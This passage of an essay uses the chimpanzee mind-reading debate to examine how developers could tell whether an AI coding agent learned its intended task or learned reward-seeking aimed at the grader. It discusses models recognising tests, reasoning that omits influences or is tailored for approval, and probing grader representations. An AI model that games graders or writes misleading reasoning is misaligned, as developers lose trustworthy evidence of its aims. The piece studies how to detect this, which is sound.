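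Lurz proposed a harder test. A chimpanzee learns that its rival takes yellow bananas but ignores fake orange ones, and separately that a red barrier makes yellow things look orange. The test is whether it then expects the rival to ignore a yellow banana behind a red barrier. Buckner shows in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* that this test fails too, because the chimpanzee could pass it using only the rule that yellow things behind red barriers have the same consequences as orange things in the open.

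Buckner thinks better experiments won't end the dispute, because the same objection applies to every concept. People recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell. A sceptic could say people have no concept of a cow, only of that combination of signs, and a horse in a good enough cow costume would fool them. The two sides first have to agree on what would count as representing a cow, or a mental state.

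Halina accepts that no single experiment can exclude a rule about visible behaviour, but she still counts success as evidence. Chimpanzees treat closed eyes, a turned head and an opaque barrier as the same kind of situation. These have little in common except that the other animal can't see, so a varied set of experiments can support a conclusion that no single experiment can. She also points out that sceptics tend to supply the rule after each result, and a theory that can fit any result this way doesn't predict the next one.

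### Does the argument apply to trained models?

The objection that a model learned only whatever passes the tests applies almost unchanged to a coding agent. Suppose an agent reads a bug report, works out the cause and writes a repair. A rule that went straight from that kind of report to that kind of repair, without working out the cause, would produce the same code, so someone can raise the objection whatever tests the agent passes.

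If this means that the agent has a patchwork of separate rules, Halina's reply works well. The tester can ask which rules it has and what they predict for the next test. The programs that matched letter fragments show that a patchwork can do surprisingly well, but it should fail more often on new kinds of case. Suppose the agent has a 30 percent chance of passing each new kind if it has a patchwork, and a 90 percent chance if it learned the task. Passing five independent kinds then favours the explanation that it learned the task by 3⁵, or 243, to 1.

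Reward-seeking is a more serious rival explanation because a single rule would explain the results of every test. Halina concedes that the case for mind-reading would fail if all the experiments shared a visible cue that could explain the results. Tests of AI models may well share such a cue, since they all look like something that somebody will grade.

The comparison with chimpanzees breaks down because telling the two explanations apart matters more for models. If a chimpanzee's rule about clear lines matched seeing perfectly, it would behave like a mind-reader everywhere, and a person who only wanted to predict its behaviour wouldn't need to decide between the two. A reward-seeker and a model with the intended aim may behave alike in the tests but differently elsewhere, so a developer has good reason to find out which one they have.

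Both sides of the chimpanzee debate have appealed to simplicity. *Snipping or Editing?* describes behaviour-reading as a chain from the rival's behaviour to beliefs about that behaviour and then to action. Mind-reading adds a link for beliefs about the rival's mind, so by this count behaviour-reading is simpler. But the *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) describes an attempt by the philosopher Elliott Sober to support mind-reading with model selection, which weighs how well a theory fits the data against how complicated it is.

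Adding an intermediate concept can make an explanation simpler. If four visible situations each call for the same five responses, separate rules would need 4 × 5 = 20 connections. Connecting every situation to one concept of seeing, and that concept to every response, takes 4 + 5 = 9. This simplicity counts against separate rules, but it doesn't favor "seeing" over "has a clear line to it", which also needs only nine connections.

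For the same reason, simplicity counts against a model having thousands of separate tricks but does little to separate the intended aim from reward-seeking. A goal that is short to state, such as "do what the grader rewards", isn't necessarily easy for a network to learn. Any preference for simpler explanations belongs in the starting odds, which affect the final odds. In the worked case, if reward-seeking had started at 1 percent instead of 5, with the intended task still at 20 percent, the final odds would have been 5 to 4 in favour of the intended task.

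**Knowledge of the training process.** Karg and colleagues argue that their chimpanzees couldn't have learned a rule about screens by watching others, because they lived in a forest and had probably never seen anyone look through one. Developers can examine a model's history much more closely. They can search the training data for the test answers, count how often a shortcut and the intended task called for different behaviour, and look for flaws in the grader that would have rewarded a trick. If tricks never earned reward in training, the tester can consider it less likely that the model learned one. But the records can't show whether the model learned the intended aim or reward-seeking where both earned the same reward. The model may also have picked up habits from pretraining data, which is too large for anyone to check thoroughly.

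**Interventions on beliefs.** The goggles test and the contrastive test both keep the task the same and vary one thing. Two groups of infants watch the same blindfolded adult after different earlier experiences, while two copies of a model get the same programming task with different planted beliefs. Since only the experience or the beliefs differ, the task itself can't explain a difference in behaviour. Højmark and colleagues add that the intervention must change what the model believes about the grader without altering its other beliefs or tendencies. They suggest using the same approach for other traits that are hard to measure because models recognise tests.

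A sceptic like Lurz could still say that the model doesn't aim to get reward and has merely learned to write whatever its documents associate with high scores. This objection matters less for testing models than for studying chimpanzees. The developer needs to know whether the model would change its behaviour to suit the grader against the users' wishes, and a model that had only learned this association would also do that.

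### Evidence from inside the model

The tester can also look for signs of how a model reached its answer. Two agents may submit the same repair even though one wrote in its reasoning that a bad value came from another function and the other wrote that the tests check only one input. Researchers can also search the model's *activations* (the numbers its network computes as it works) for patterns associated with concepts such as "grader". Such evidence is most useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour.

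A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its behavior, as it did in some of the o3 transcripts, and it may be tailored to win a reader's approval. Reasoning that never mentions the grader is therefore weaker evidence against exploitation than an open plan to exploit the grader is evidence for it.

Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use, as in the orbit networks, where researchers could read out the force on a planet. Researchers have stronger evidence that the model uses a pattern if suppressing it changes the behaviour, as Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader. But suppressing a pattern can also disrupt other things the model was doing, so researchers need to compare the effect with what happens when they suppress an unrelated pattern.

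Researchers also have to decide what the pattern represents, which is the same problem as in Buckner's cow example. A pattern that appears whenever a model is being graded might stand for the grader, for software tests, or just for the tidy wording that graded tasks tend to have. To find out which, researchers need tasks that have some of these features without the others, such as a carelessly worded task that the model is told will be graded and a tidily worded one that it is told will not be.
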